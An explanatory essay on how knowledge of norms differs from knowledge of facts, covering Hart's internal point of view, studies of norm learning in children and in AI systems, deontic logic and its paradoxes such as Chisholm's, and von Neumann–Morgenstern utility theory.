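# Representing and learning norms: how knowledge of what one ought to do, value or believe differs from knowledge of facts

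## What normative knowledge is and what it would mean to learn it

Normative knowledge is knowledge of what an agent ought to do, value or believe, while descriptive knowledge is knowledge of what is the case. A pharmacist has descriptive knowledge if she knows that a drug lowers blood pressure, and normative knowledge if she also knows that she ought not to hand it over without a prescription. Philosophers have long argued about how the two relate, and psychologists and computer scientists have added the more practical question of how a child, a newcomer or a machine could acquire normative knowledge.

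Much normative knowledge concerns norms. A norm is a standard that marks conduct as required, permitted or forbidden, possibly only under stated conditions. Laws are norms, and so are many unwritten rules. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) covers rules against theft and promise-breaking, as well as rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk.

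*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can learn unfamiliar norms, opens with a new member of staff, or a robot, arriving for the first day at a care home. Nobody has written down where to walk in the corridors without disturbing residents, when a person may change the television channel, or how residents line up for snacks. The newcomer has to work out these rules from what people do and from their frowns and corrections. Nothing physical stops the newcomer from walking to the front of the snack queue, so learning which moves are possible would not reveal the rule.

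### Facts, norms and facts about norms

Suppose that residents with walking frames collect their snacks before everyone else. "Residents with frames go first" is then a true descriptive statement, which a few afternoons of watching would confirm. "Residents with frames ought to go first" is a normative statement. Most of the confusion comes from sentences like "People here accept a rule that residents with frames go first." This sentence mentions a rule, but it is descriptive because it reports what a group accepts. Someone who thinks the rule is silly can still say it sincerely.

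The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished internal from external statements about rules. As Shapiro (2006) explains in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, "You ought to take off your hat in church" is for Hart an internal statement, which normally expresses the speaker's own acceptance of the rule. "Episcopalians accept a rule" about hats is an external statement, usually made by people who do not accept the rule themselves.

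The corridor, television and queue examples all involve norms of conduct, but norms also apply to what people value and believe. The newcomer may come to think that she ought to care more about a resident's dignity than about keeping the snack round on schedule, and that she ought not to judge a resident confused merely because he is slow to answer. Norms about value and belief are harder to pick up by watching, because colleagues can't see someone reach a hasty conclusion the way they can see someone jump a queue.

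### What "learning a norm" can mean

A supervisor who says that a new worker at a care home has learned to let people with walking frames go first in the queue could mean any of three things. The worker may have learned that the people at the home hold this rule, which is a fact about a group. She may have learned that she ought to follow it. Or she may have become motivated to follow it, even when nobody is looking. These tend to occur together, but a learner can have any one without the others.

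After a week, a visiting inspector could list every rule of the home without regarding any of them as binding on anybody. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because he wants to avoid punishment. Such a person knows the rules and keeps them. On Shapiro's reading of Hart, he lacks acceptance, which is a commitment to conform, to criticise others who do not, to refrain from criticising people who make such criticisms, and to express the criticism in words such as "ought" and "wrong". When nobody breaks a rule, an observer could not tell the bad man from someone who accepts the rules.

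Accepting a rule in Hart's sense does not require judging that one really ought to follow it. People accept rules out of deference to tradition or a wish to fit in, and judges may apply the law for their pay. Hart allowed that they may do so while seeing that the rules are morally objectionable, so a worker can be guided by a rule she judges to be wrong. A worker can also conclude that staff ought to knock before entering a bedroom in a home where nobody knocks and nobody minds. If she is right, she has learned what she ought to do without learning a rule of the group, since the group has no such rule.

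The best evidence that people can judge that they ought to do something without being moved to do it comes from children. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, gave four scented stickers to each of 102 children aged three to eight. They let some of the children share the stickers with a child who would visit later, and asked the others how many they themselves should share. Children of every age said they should share equally, but among those given the real choice, only the seven- and eight-year-olds did so. The younger children thought the norm applied to themselves as well as to others, and they predicted that other children had shared fairly. Performance on tests of self-control, such as saying "night" to a picture of the sun, did not explain the change with age. In a second study, children aged three to six correctly predicted that they would favour themselves. Smith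 and colleagues concluded that children knew the norm early and gave it more weight as they grew older.

One could resist that reading in two ways. First, a three-year-old who says "I should share" may be reporting what adults demand, in which case she has learned a fact about adults but not yet that she ought to share. Second, some philosophers, called internalists about moral motivation, hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something feels some pull towards doing it. The sticker experiment does not refute them, because a child could feel a weak pull towards sharing but want the stickers more. It does show that a correct answer to "what should you do?" is poor evidence of what the speaker will do.

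In humans, learning a norm may also bring the motivation to follow it. In an influential model by Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one innate mechanism infers a norm from behaviour and passes it to another, which stores the norm and automatically produces motivation to comply and to punish violators. On rival accounts, people comply for instrumental reasons, to gain something or to escape a reprimand, and would stop if the reward or threat went away. Even if Sripada and Stich are right, their model describes human minds, and a care robot could store the queue rule as a database entry without any motive to follow it.

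### What people do and what they approve of

Social psychologists use the word "norm" more broadly. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) separated descriptive norms, meaning what most people do, from injunctive norms, meaning what most people approve or disapprove of, and showed that the two can differ. They either cleaned the floor of a hospital car park or covered it with rubbish, then watched what 139 returning visitors did with a handbill tucked under the windscreen wiper. Overall, 41% dropped it when the floor was littered, against 11% when it was clean. When an accomplice had just dropped a handbill in front of the visitor, which drew attention to the floor, the figures were 54% and 6%; when the accomplice just walked by, they were 32% and 14%. The experiment changed the evidence of what other people did, while public disapproval of littering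 presumably stayed the same.

Littering in the clean garage fell from 14% to 6%, which interested the researchers because simple imitation would have raised it. But the drop was not statistically significant by itself. Neither was the difference in a follow-up at an amusement park, where 18% of people littered on a spotless path and 10% on a path with one stray handbill. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a chapter in an open textbook, describes a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues in which the state of the surroundings again affected littering, but even a single piece of litter could lead people to drop their own. The evidence therefore seems stronger that people are influenced by what others commonly do than that one stray item reduces littering.

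A learner who counted the handbills dropped in a dirty garage would wrongly conclude that littering is permissible. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, give the example of cheating, which is common but which few people would call permissible. Their program therefore stores two separate values for each kind of behaviour: how often it happens and whether it is obligatory, optional or impermissible. It learns the frequency from sentences such as "People never eat on the bus" and the evaluation from sentences such as "You should not eat on the bus."

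People sometimes treat what is common as what is required. In studies that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, children and adults in the United States and China who learned that a behaviour was common in a group then thought badly of members who did otherwise. Young children sometimes infer a rule from seeing an action once. Inferring rules from behaviour is a reasonable shortcut, because people often do what they approve of, but it leads learners to mistake habits for rules. For Hart, both are regularities in what most members of a group do, but a group has a rule only if deviation draws criticism, members regard the criticism as legitimate, and they treat the pattern as a common standard. If most residents of a home sit by the window after lunch and nobody cares who sits elsewhere, sitting there is only a habit.

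Cialdini and colleagues describe their distinction as one between "is" and "ought", which is misleading in one respect. An injunctive norm concerns what people think ought to happen, but that they think so is a fact about them. A survey could establish, for example, that most of the residents disapprove of changing the channel during the news. A newcomer who has learned every injunctive norm of the home knows what the group thinks ought to happen, which does not settle whether she ought to comply.

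### Direction of fit

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) quotes her point that if the shopper's list doesn't match his purchases, the mistake is in what he did, whereas if the detective's record doesn't match them, the mistake is in the record. As Thompson (1998) puts it in *Intention*, the detective fixes the mismatch by altering his list, and the shopper by altering the contents of the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, whereas the world is supposed to match a desire or a norm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses the same contrast to sort mental attitudes, with believing and suspecting on one side and desiring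 and hoping on the other.

Direction of fit runs into problems as a definition of belief and desire. Michael Smith proposed that a belief tends to disappear when its holder has a perception with the contrary content, while a desire tends to persist and to dispose its holder to change things. Sobel and Copp answer that an experienced driver who seems to see a puddle on a hot road still believes the road is dry. The perception dislodges the belief only if the driver believes the perception is accurate, so the definition of belief is circular. Some desires also fail the test, such as those of a fan who stops rooting for a team once it starts losing. Sobel and Copp find similar circularity in versions that define belief and desire by where the mistake lies when mind and world don't match. Direction of fit therefore will not explain belief and desire to someone who lacks both notions, though it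 can still mark a contrast for someone who has them.

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that some representations both describe and direct. A parent who tells a child "We don't eat peas with our fingers" is describing what people do and directing the child to do the same. Millikan suggests that people mostly grasp social norms, such as waiting in orderly queues, as description and directive together, and that separating the two takes a more sophisticated mind. Under Ward's (2026) stricter condition, a directive state must help a system reach an outcome under varying conditions and must be separable from any particular behaviour. A robot that had only a fixed habit of turning left would not meet that condition for the corridor rule, but one that found another quiet route when a trolley blocked the way might.

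The newcomer's note that "nobody changes the channel during the news" is a belief about a norm, so it can be wrong. The norm itself is a standard for judging what residents do. If a resident changes the channel during the news, the newcomer can't tell from this alone whether the note is mistaken or the resident has broken the rule.

### How a learner acquires an ordinary fact

Learning norms can be compared with ordinary empirical learning. Suppose the newcomer wants to know only what happens at the snack trolley. Hypothesis F is that residents with frames usually go first, and hypothesis A is that people go in order of arrival. She starts with a prior, the probability she gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. Her prior is 0.2 for F and 0.8 for A, because most queues she has known went in order of arrival. Each hypothesis also has a likelihood, the probability of the data if that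 hypothesis is true. Suppose the probability that a late-arriving resident with a frame gets ahead is 0.9 if F is true and 0.3 if A is true, since people sometimes wave others through out of kindness.

She then sees a resident with a frame go ahead of an earlier arrival. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of F:

P(F | data) = P(data | F) × P(F) / P(data) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

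If a second such event is independent of the first given either hypothesis, it raises the probability to about 0.69. She can now predict that the next late arrival with a frame will get ahead with probability 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.3, or about 0.72.

A loss function measures how bad a prediction was. With squared error, the loss on her prediction of 0.72 is about 0.08 if the resident gets ahead and about 0.51 if not. To find out whether she has learned the pattern or just memorised a few accidents, she adds up her losses on snack rounds she didn't learn from. If the total is high, she was wrong, regardless of what she or anyone else thinks of the queue.

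### What changes when the object is a norm

F can be split into two hypotheses. Residents with frames may go first because the home has a rule, or they may do so from habit, perhaps because they sit nearest the trolley. Both hypotheses give the same likelihood, 0.9. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of their likelihoods, which here is 1, so a hundred more snack rounds of this kind would not change the odds. Corrections can distinguish the two. If a resident who pushes in gets a rebuke half the time under a rule and one time in twenty under a habit, a single rebuke multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by ten.

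Rebukes no longer help when the learner has to choose between "the home has this rule and one ought to follow it" and "the home has this rule and one has no reason to follow it". They are equally likely on both hypotheses unless the learner already assumes some link between what residents enforce and what is right. Hume's law, the claim that no set of facts by itself entails an ought, describes the logical form of this gap. The learner's starting hypotheses therefore matter a good deal. They may be about the group or about what one ought to do, and they may take the form of rules, rankings of outcomes or something else.

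Bayesian methods also require a prior, and Olson and Forbus avoid them partly because it is unclear how anyone would obtain priors for norms. In *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda in AI alignment, Demski writes that a Bayesian learner can manage without perfectly trustworthy labels, but only if it has the right prior. Demski thinks a prior copied from people would be mostly but not entirely right, because people do not endorse all their own reactions.

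What people do is ambiguous evidence of a norm, because they may be acting from habit or violating the norm. Other people's silence is ambiguous too. Olson and Forbus describe a child in a steakhouse who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor while nobody reacts. The child can infer that throwing shells is not forbidden, but not whether it is optional or expected. Instruction is more explicit, but an instructor can be wrong.

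For the loss function and the test, researchers usually score a learner against a gold standard, a source of labels that they treat as correct. The newcomer has a fair substitute when she tests the claim that the residents hold the queue rule. She can predict who will be rebuked next week, or in another wing where the same rule applies, and count her errors. To test the claim that one ought to follow the rule, she could ask the manager to mark her answers, but the manager may be mistaken, and so may a majority of the residents. Demski draws a comparison with correct English, which nearly everyone learns even though it is not quite what people say, what any list of rules prescribes, or whatever a qualified judge accepts. The comparison gives some reason to think that people can learn such things, but it doesn't establish which errors a learner of norms should count.

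## Obligations in formal logic

A newcomer who has learned some norms still has to work out what they require in situations nobody has mentioned. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, studies this kind of reasoning. Medieval philosophers in Europe and the Islamic world compared obligation with necessity, but the modern subject grew rapidly after the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's work in 1951.

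### Standard deontic logic

The best-known system, standard deontic logic, adds one symbol to ordinary propositional logic. Op means that it ought to be that p, or that p is obligatory. Two more symbols follow by definition. Pp, "it is permitted that p", is short for ¬O¬p, so p is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory. Fp, "it is forbidden that p", is short for O¬p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), revised in November 2026, lists two axioms about obligation:

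K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)

D: Op → ¬O¬p

Suppose it ought to be that if a nurse visits a patient, she washes her hands, and it also ought to be that she visits. Then, by axiom K, it ought to be that she washes her hands. By axiom D, nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. A further rule makes every logical truth obligatory. Logicians mostly accept this odd-sounding rule because it keeps the mathematics simple.

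Each possible world has a set of ideal worlds, which are acceptable by its standards and in which everything obligatory happens. Op is true in a world if p holds in all of its ideal worlds, Pp if p holds in at least one, and Fp if p holds in none. D holds because the set must have at least one member. If p and ¬p were both obligatory, both would have to hold in some ideal world, which is impossible.

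In the logic of knowledge, "if someone knows that p, then p" is an axiom, because nobody can know a falsehood. The matching principle for obligation, Op → p ("if p ought to be the case, then p"), must fail, or nobody could ever break an obligation. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published a logic of "ought" in 1926 that had this flaw. Karl Menger later proved that in Mally's system something ought to be the case exactly when it is the case. In possible-worlds terms, the actual world is always among those compatible with what someone knows, but it need not be among the ideal ones. Logicians can still add the weaker principle O(Op → p), "it ought to be that whatever ought to be the case is the case", which holds if every ideal world is ideal by its own standards.

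Standard deontic logic lacks the axiom Op → p (if p is obligatory, then p is true), and the logic of belief lacks the matching axiom Bp → p because people believe falsehoods. The failure of Op → p therefore does not by itself distinguish norms from descriptive matters. Beliefs and obligations still differ in direction of fit, but standard deontic logic has no formula for that difference.

Standard deontic logic also treats every proposition p as obligatory, forbidden or optional, and whatever is not forbidden as permitted. But before any law on the subject existed, it may have been legally undecided whether a website could store people's search data. So finding no rule against something does not show a learner that it is permitted.

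### Ross's paradox

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross pointed out an odd consequence of reasoning about obligations in this way. If you ought to post a letter, then you ought to post it or burn it. This follows by K, because "if you post the letter, you post it or burn it" is a logical truth and therefore obligatory.

One can defend the inference. The letter gets posted in every ideal world, so "posted or burnt" is also true in every ideal world. Burning the letter remains forbidden, because nobody can post a letter they have burnt. Someone who burns it fulfils the obligation to post it or burn it but violates the obligation to post it. On this view the conclusion sounds wrong only because people who say "post it or burn it" usually mean that either will do.

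The defence works for a reasoner who keeps the original obligation in mind. It works less well if she tells an assistant only the weaker one, that he ought to post the letter or burn it, because he may then burn it. Weakening a descriptive statement doesn't carry this risk. An assistant who is told only that the letter has been posted or burned learns less than he might have, but he won't think he has been given a choice.

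Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, block the inference by allowing obligations only about single, simple contents. They took the idea partly from the Sanskrit philosophical school of Mīmāṃsā, which held that a command has a single goal. As a result, their logic cannot express "you ought to pay the fine or appeal" as one obligation, although people have many obligations of that form.

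### Chisholm's four sentences

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies once someone has violated another obligation. If you have hurt a friend, you ought to apologise; if you return a library book late, you ought to pay the fine. In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic cannot represent such obligations properly. These are the sentences and their most natural translations, with g for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming":

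1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours: Og
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming: O(g → t)
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬g → O¬t
4. Jones does not go: ¬g

The story is perfectly consistent, and no sentence in it follows from the others. The translations, however, lead to a contradiction in four steps:

5. Og → Ot, from 2 by K
6. Ot, from 1 and 5
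7. O¬t, from 3 and 4
8. ¬O¬t, from 6 by D

Jones ought to tell and ought not to tell, which D rules out.

O stands outside the conditional in line 2 and inside it in line 3. Translating both lines the same way removes the contradiction, but one of Chisholm's two sentences about telling then follows from another line, although each was meant to add information. If line 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from Og alone, because Jones goes in every ideal world and a conditional in propositional logic is true whenever its "if" part is false. By the same reasoning, it ought to be that if Jones doesn't go, he burns down his neighbours' house. If line 2 becomes g → Ot instead, it follows from the fact that Jones doesn't go, and so does "if Jones goes, he ought to insult his neighbours".

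Giving up D doesn't help much either, though some philosophers would welcome it because they think people can face real moral dilemmas. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that the four sentences do not describe a dilemma, and that without D one can still derive that Jones ought to tell and ought not to tell. These two obligations together make everything obligatory, because a contradiction entails every statement. The system also yields the strange duty to go and not tell. In the encyclopedia's example of this problem, known as the pragmatic oddity, someone who breaks a promise ought both to keep it and to apologise for not keeping it.

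Another idea is to attach times to obligations, so that the duty to keep a promise lapses on Friday, when the promise is broken, and the duty to apologise begins on Saturday. This does not work as well for Jones, who would presumably phone before setting out, while his duty to go still holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* also gives a version in which time plays no part: there ought to be no dogs in a neighbourhood; if there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs; if there are dogs, there ought to be signs; and there are dogs.

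### When a conditional obligation becomes a plain one

Nearly all deontic logicians now agree that standard deontic logic cannot express sentences like "if Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell". Many write conditional obligations as O(q | p), "if p, it ought to be that q", by analogy with conditional probability. They then need to say when one may drop the condition, or "detach" the obligation:

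Factual detachment: from p and O(q | p), infer Oq.

Deontic detachment: from Op and O(q | p), infer Oq.

By factual detachment, Jones ought not to tell, because he stays at home, but by deontic detachment he ought to tell, because he ought to go. Using both rules without restriction therefore brings the contradiction back. In *Dynamic Thoughts on Ifs and Oughts*, Willer describes the received view as a choice between the two rules.

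Factual detachment is the more useful rule for deciding what to do now, as when Jones is staying at home and needs to know whether to pick up the phone. But it can also imply that someone ought to do the wrong he plans to do. Suppose that if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently, and that he is going to kill her although he could easily refrain. Factual detachment then implies that he ought to kill her gently. Since killing gently is killing, the inference behind Ross's paradox implies that he ought to kill her. Deontic detachment avoids this result and is consistent with the idea that breaking one duty does not release a person from other duties that depend on it. However, it cannot tell Jones what to do once he has decided to stay at home.

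José Carmo and Andrew Jones tried to keep something of both by distinguishing two kinds of "ought". Ideally, the Jones of the example ought to go and tell, but actually, given what he has decided, he ought not to tell. These conclusions don't contradict each other because they use different operators. Two objections appear in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy: "ought" doesn't seem to be ambiguous in this way, and the two kinds cannot both guide action, since nobody can do what both require. The second is more serious, because someone who asks what to do wants one answer. Researchers still use and revise the system. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) includes it among the logics for checking the reasoning of language models. A 2017 paper found a conflict between some of the system's conditions, and Carmo and Jones published a revision in 2022. *Classification and deontic explosion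 for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) takes up the same subject.

### Ranking worlds from better to worse

Standard deontic logic sorts worlds into ideal and non-ideal, but doesn't distinguish better from worse among the non-ideal ones. In 1969 the Swedish philosopher Bengt Hansson proposed ranking all worlds by how good they are. O(q | p) is true if q holds in all the best worlds in which p holds, and plain Oq is true if q holds in all the best worlds overall. Sometimes there are no best worlds, because every world has a better one. A more careful definition covers that case by making O(q | p) true if there is some world where both p and q hold, and q also holds in every p-world at least as good as that one.

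Only four kinds of world matter for Jones. One ranking that fits the story, from best to worst, is:

1. Jones goes and tells.
2. Jones goes without telling.
3. Jones stays at home and doesn't tell.
4. Jones stays at home and tells them he is coming.

Jones goes in the best world, so he ought to go. The best world in which he goes is one in which he tells, and the best world in which he stays at home is one in which he doesn't tell. All three norms come out true, along with the fact that he doesn't go, and none of the four statements follows from the others.

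Deontic detachment is valid here. If p holds in all the best worlds, then the best worlds are also the best p-worlds, so whatever holds in all the best p-worlds ought to be the case. Factual detachment fails, because the fact that Jones stays at home doesn't change which worlds are best. Even though he stays at home, he still ought, unconditionally, to say that he is coming.

Defenders of rankings usually add a restricted form of factual detachment, which applies only when the condition is settled and nobody can change it. Once the last bus has gone, Jones can no longer go, so one can conclude that he ought not to tell. The restriction also deals with Doe's case, because he can still refrain from killing his mother and so the rule does not apply. But someone has to decide what counts as settled, and it is unclear whether Jones merely making up his mind to stay is enough.

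The linguist Angelika Kratzer reached a similar view by studying ordinary language. In a simplified version of Kratzer's account, the "if" clause narrows the worlds under consideration, and "ought" picks out the best of those that remain. This has the advantage of building the meaning of a conditional obligation from the ordinary meanings of "if" and "ought", rather than treating the whole as an idiom.

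Considering only the best possible worlds gives poor advice when the outcome is uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher John Horty. A man with $5 can keep it or gamble it, either winning another $5 or losing what he has. In the best worlds he gambles and wins, so by this standard it ought to be that he gambles. But without knowing the odds, nobody would advise him to gamble. The miners' puzzle, in which the right choice depends on what the agent knows, raises a related problem.

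### Rules without truth values

All these logics treat obligations as true or false at a world. Many philosophers deny that norms can be either. "Shut the door" can be obeyed or ignored, but it makes no sense to call it true. The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen described the resulting problem, now called Jørgensen's dilemma, in the 1930s. Inference is normally supposed to preserve truth from premises to conclusion, so if norms are neither true nor false, they cannot be premises or conclusions. Yet "keep this promise" seems to follow inescapably from "keep all your promises" and "this is one of your promises".

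One answer is to move from norms to statements about norms. "By the rules of this home, staff ought to knock" is true or false even if the rule itself isn't. But this makes the logic a theory of descriptive statements about what some code requires. Makinson and van der Torre (2003), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, take another route and treat a norm as a pair (a, x), meaning "in situation a, x is required". The pair is neither true nor false, and nobody can negate it or join it to another with "and". Logic serves only as the "secretarial assistant" to a set of such pairs, and its work has three steps:

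1. Take everything that follows from the facts.
2. Collect the requirement x from each norm (a, x) whose condition a is among those consequences.
3. Take everything that follows from the collected requirements.

If G is the set of norms, A the facts and Cn(X) everything that follows from X, the output is Cn(G(Cn(A))).

Jones's norms are (⊤, g), (g, t) and (¬g, ¬t). Because ⊤ stands for any logical truth, the norm to go applies unconditionally. Given the fact ¬g, the output contains g and ¬t, so he ought to go and ought not to tell, which is the pragmatic oddity again. Makinson and van der Torre also define a version that reuses outputs as inputs. In that version, the obligation to go produces an obligation to tell, so the output contains both t and ¬t, a contradiction.

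Their remedy is to keep as many norms as possible while requiring the output to be consistent with the facts. Since Jones isn't going, they set aside (⊤, g) when deciding what he should do now. The other two norms stay, but only (¬g, ¬t) applies, so he ought not to tell. Factual detachment therefore holds except for norms that the consistency requirement removes. Deontic detachment is available only in the version that reuses outputs. In that version, Jones ought to go and tell if he has not yet decided, and ought not to tell if he stays at home, which both seem right.

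Ross's paradox remains, because the third step still leads from "post the letter" to "post it or burn it". Input/output logic handles gaps in a code better. Makinson and van der Torre distinguish negative permission, where a code doesn't prohibit something, from positive permission, where the code grants it explicitly or by implication. In their comparison of current approaches, Engesser and Ciabattoni say that input/output logics handle factual detachment naturally, that logics based on rankings have difficulty with it, and that neither kind handles dilemmas well. In their own logic, each norm has a weight, and the agent chooses the decision whose violations have the smallest total weight.

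### Defaults and priorities

A defeasible rule holds by default and gives way to an exception or a stronger rule. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, use Plato's example that one ought to return what one has borrowed, unless it is a weapon and its owner has since gone mad. Default logic represents such rules with a condition, a conclusion and a consistency check. One may draw the conclusion if the condition has been proved and nothing else that has been proved rules the conclusion out. New information can therefore overturn an earlier conclusion, which never happens in classical logic.

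Default logic gives the wrong result for Jones if we treat "Jones goes" as the conclusion of a default. The fact that he doesn't go would then block that conclusion, and his duty to go would disappear, just as the duty to return the weapon does. But Jones still has his duty and has violated it, whereas an exception releases the madman's friend from his. The logic therefore has to distinguish what happens from what ought to happen.

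Defeasible deontic logic can represent norms that have exceptions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes a system with strict rules, defeasible rules, defeaters that can only block a conclusion, and a superiority relation that settles conflicts between rules. For example, a traffic code may forbid drivers to proceed at a red light but permit them to turn right if it is safe. The permission works as a defeater that blocks the prohibition, so a driver who turns right safely does not violate the code.

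Jones's norms can be written as three defeasible rules:

- r1: Jones ought to go.
- r2: If Jones ought to go, he ought to tell.
- r3: If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell.

Jones doesn't go, so r2 and r3 conflict. Without a priority between them, neither conclusion stands. If r3 takes priority, he ought not to tell, and r1 still holds, so his failure to go still counts as a violation. This system allows both kinds of detachment and uses priorities to resolve conflicts between them. Chisholm's sentences don't state the priority, so it has to be added, although it is natural to prefer the rule written for the situation Jones is actually in. Piazza and Sabatini prefer a "credulous" reasoner, who accepts any conclusion that belongs to at least one consistent way of applying the rules, because they think a more sceptical one would discard too many workable obligations.

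In *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) write obligations as constraints on acceptable worlds, using answer set programming, a programming method with built-in defaults. They report that this resolves the old paradoxes. However, their translation gives O(p → q) and p → Oq the same constraint, and the two differ only in which world one checks for p. Chisholm's puzzle depends on that difference, so a programmer has to keep track of it outside the formula.

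### What a learner would have to acquire

If a learner knows only that Jones's duties concern whether he goes and whether he tells, there are four possible worlds to consider. If she represents norms as a set of ideal worlds, she has to find the right set among 15, since at least one world must be ideal. Chisholm's norms leave only the world in which Jones goes and tells. After learning that, she still doesn't know what he should do if he stays at home.

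A ranking would tell her, but four worlds can be ranked in 75 ways if ties are allowed. Chisholm's three norms cut these to five, which differ over whether going unannounced is better or worse than staying at home. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 worlds, which can be ranked in far more ways. Evidence about the lower ranks is also scarce, because it consists of what people demand after something has gone wrong. A newcomer in a home where everyone behaves well might learn little about the ranking below the top.

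Rules are shorter, and people can state them. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) uses defeasible reasoning to infer which norms a speaker believes from what the speaker says, and to resolve conflicts between statements. But a learner of rules must also learn their priorities and how they are divided into separate norms. Makinson and van der Torre discuss a cottage that should have neither a fence nor a dog, but that must have a fence and a warning sign if it does have a dog. When there is a dog, their method sets aside "no fence or dog" if it is a single norm, and requires a fence and a sign. If it is two norms, "no fence" can remain in force, and the method gives two rival answers, one with a fence and one without. An observer could not tell which version people follow by watching them comply with it.

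The choice of representation matters most for exceptions. In the borrowed weapon example, if borrowers in all ideal worlds both return weapons and keep them from mad owners, then no ideal world contains a borrowed weapon with a mad owner. The exception has turned into the claim that this situation ought not to arise. A ranking allows "if you borrowed it, return it" and "if you borrowed it and the owner is mad, keep it" to be true together, but only if the owner is sane in all the best worlds in which you borrowed it. This implies that if you have borrowed a weapon, its owner ought to be sane, which treats an unusual circumstance as a moral defect. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) belongs to a line of work that uses more than one level of preference for obligations with exceptions.

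Rules with priorities have no such consequence, since the rule about mad owners overrides the general one. But when the learner sees someone keep a borrowed weapon, she must still decide whether he is breaking the rule or acting on an exception, and his conduct looks the same either way. Knowing whether anyone expects him to apologise would help her decide.

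## Values as rankings, utilities and rewards

Ranking worlds from best to worst led to poor advice for the man deciding whether to gamble his $5, because good advice depends on the odds and on how much better one outcome is than another. Decision theorists represent these differences with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error, use a reward function, which gives a number to each step the agent takes. Both functions represent what somebody wants, and a learner of norms could try to learn either.

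### Valuing, preferring and being obliged

A care worker can value both a resident's privacy and his safety without a view on which matters more. But a preference always compares two things. *Decision Theory* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes someone who prefers A to B as taking A to be "more desirable or choice-worthy". People can also prefer one thing to another without valuing either. If a resident is bound to fall, the worker would rather he broke his wrist than his hip.

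Being obliged to do something differs from preferring it or thinking it better. The worker may think it would be better to stay two hours late every evening to sit with a lonely resident, and may even prefer to, but few people would think she has to. She may also be obliged to keep a resident's secret although she would prefer his family to know.

Many economists use "preference" for whatever a person is disposed to choose, so a worker who keeps a secret counts as preferring to keep it. Most philosophers and decision theorists use the word for a judgement that explains choices. In either sense, a list of someone's preferences is descriptive and doesn't settle what she ought to prefer.

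### Turning preferences into numbers

A person who can rank a few outcomes can also number them so that better outcomes get higher numbers. But numbers that show only the order can't be used to compare gambles. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 doesn't change the order of the four outcomes, but it gives the second gamble the higher average.

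In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern got more information from preferences by including preferences between lotteries. They assumed four axioms that apply to both lotteries and guaranteed outcomes. The fruit example in the third axiom comes from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022).

- Completeness: of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
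- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
- Independence: if she prefers an apple to a banana, she prefers a coin toss for an apple or a chocolate to the same toss for a banana or a chocolate. The same goes for any other odds and any other third prize.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

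The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks the options as she does. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its prizes' utilities, each multiplied by the prize's probability.

Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must get 3/4. We could also give Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, and Bangkok would then get 4. Any two utility functions for the same preferences differ only by a positive scale factor and a shift of the zero point, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is therefore three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on any such scale, but Cardiff scoring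 five times as much as Amsterdam is meaningless because it depends on the scale chosen.

Utilities also can't be compared between people. Two residents may have the same preferences about every holiday and every lottery, even though one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. Adding their utilities together requires a further assumption about how to match the two scales.

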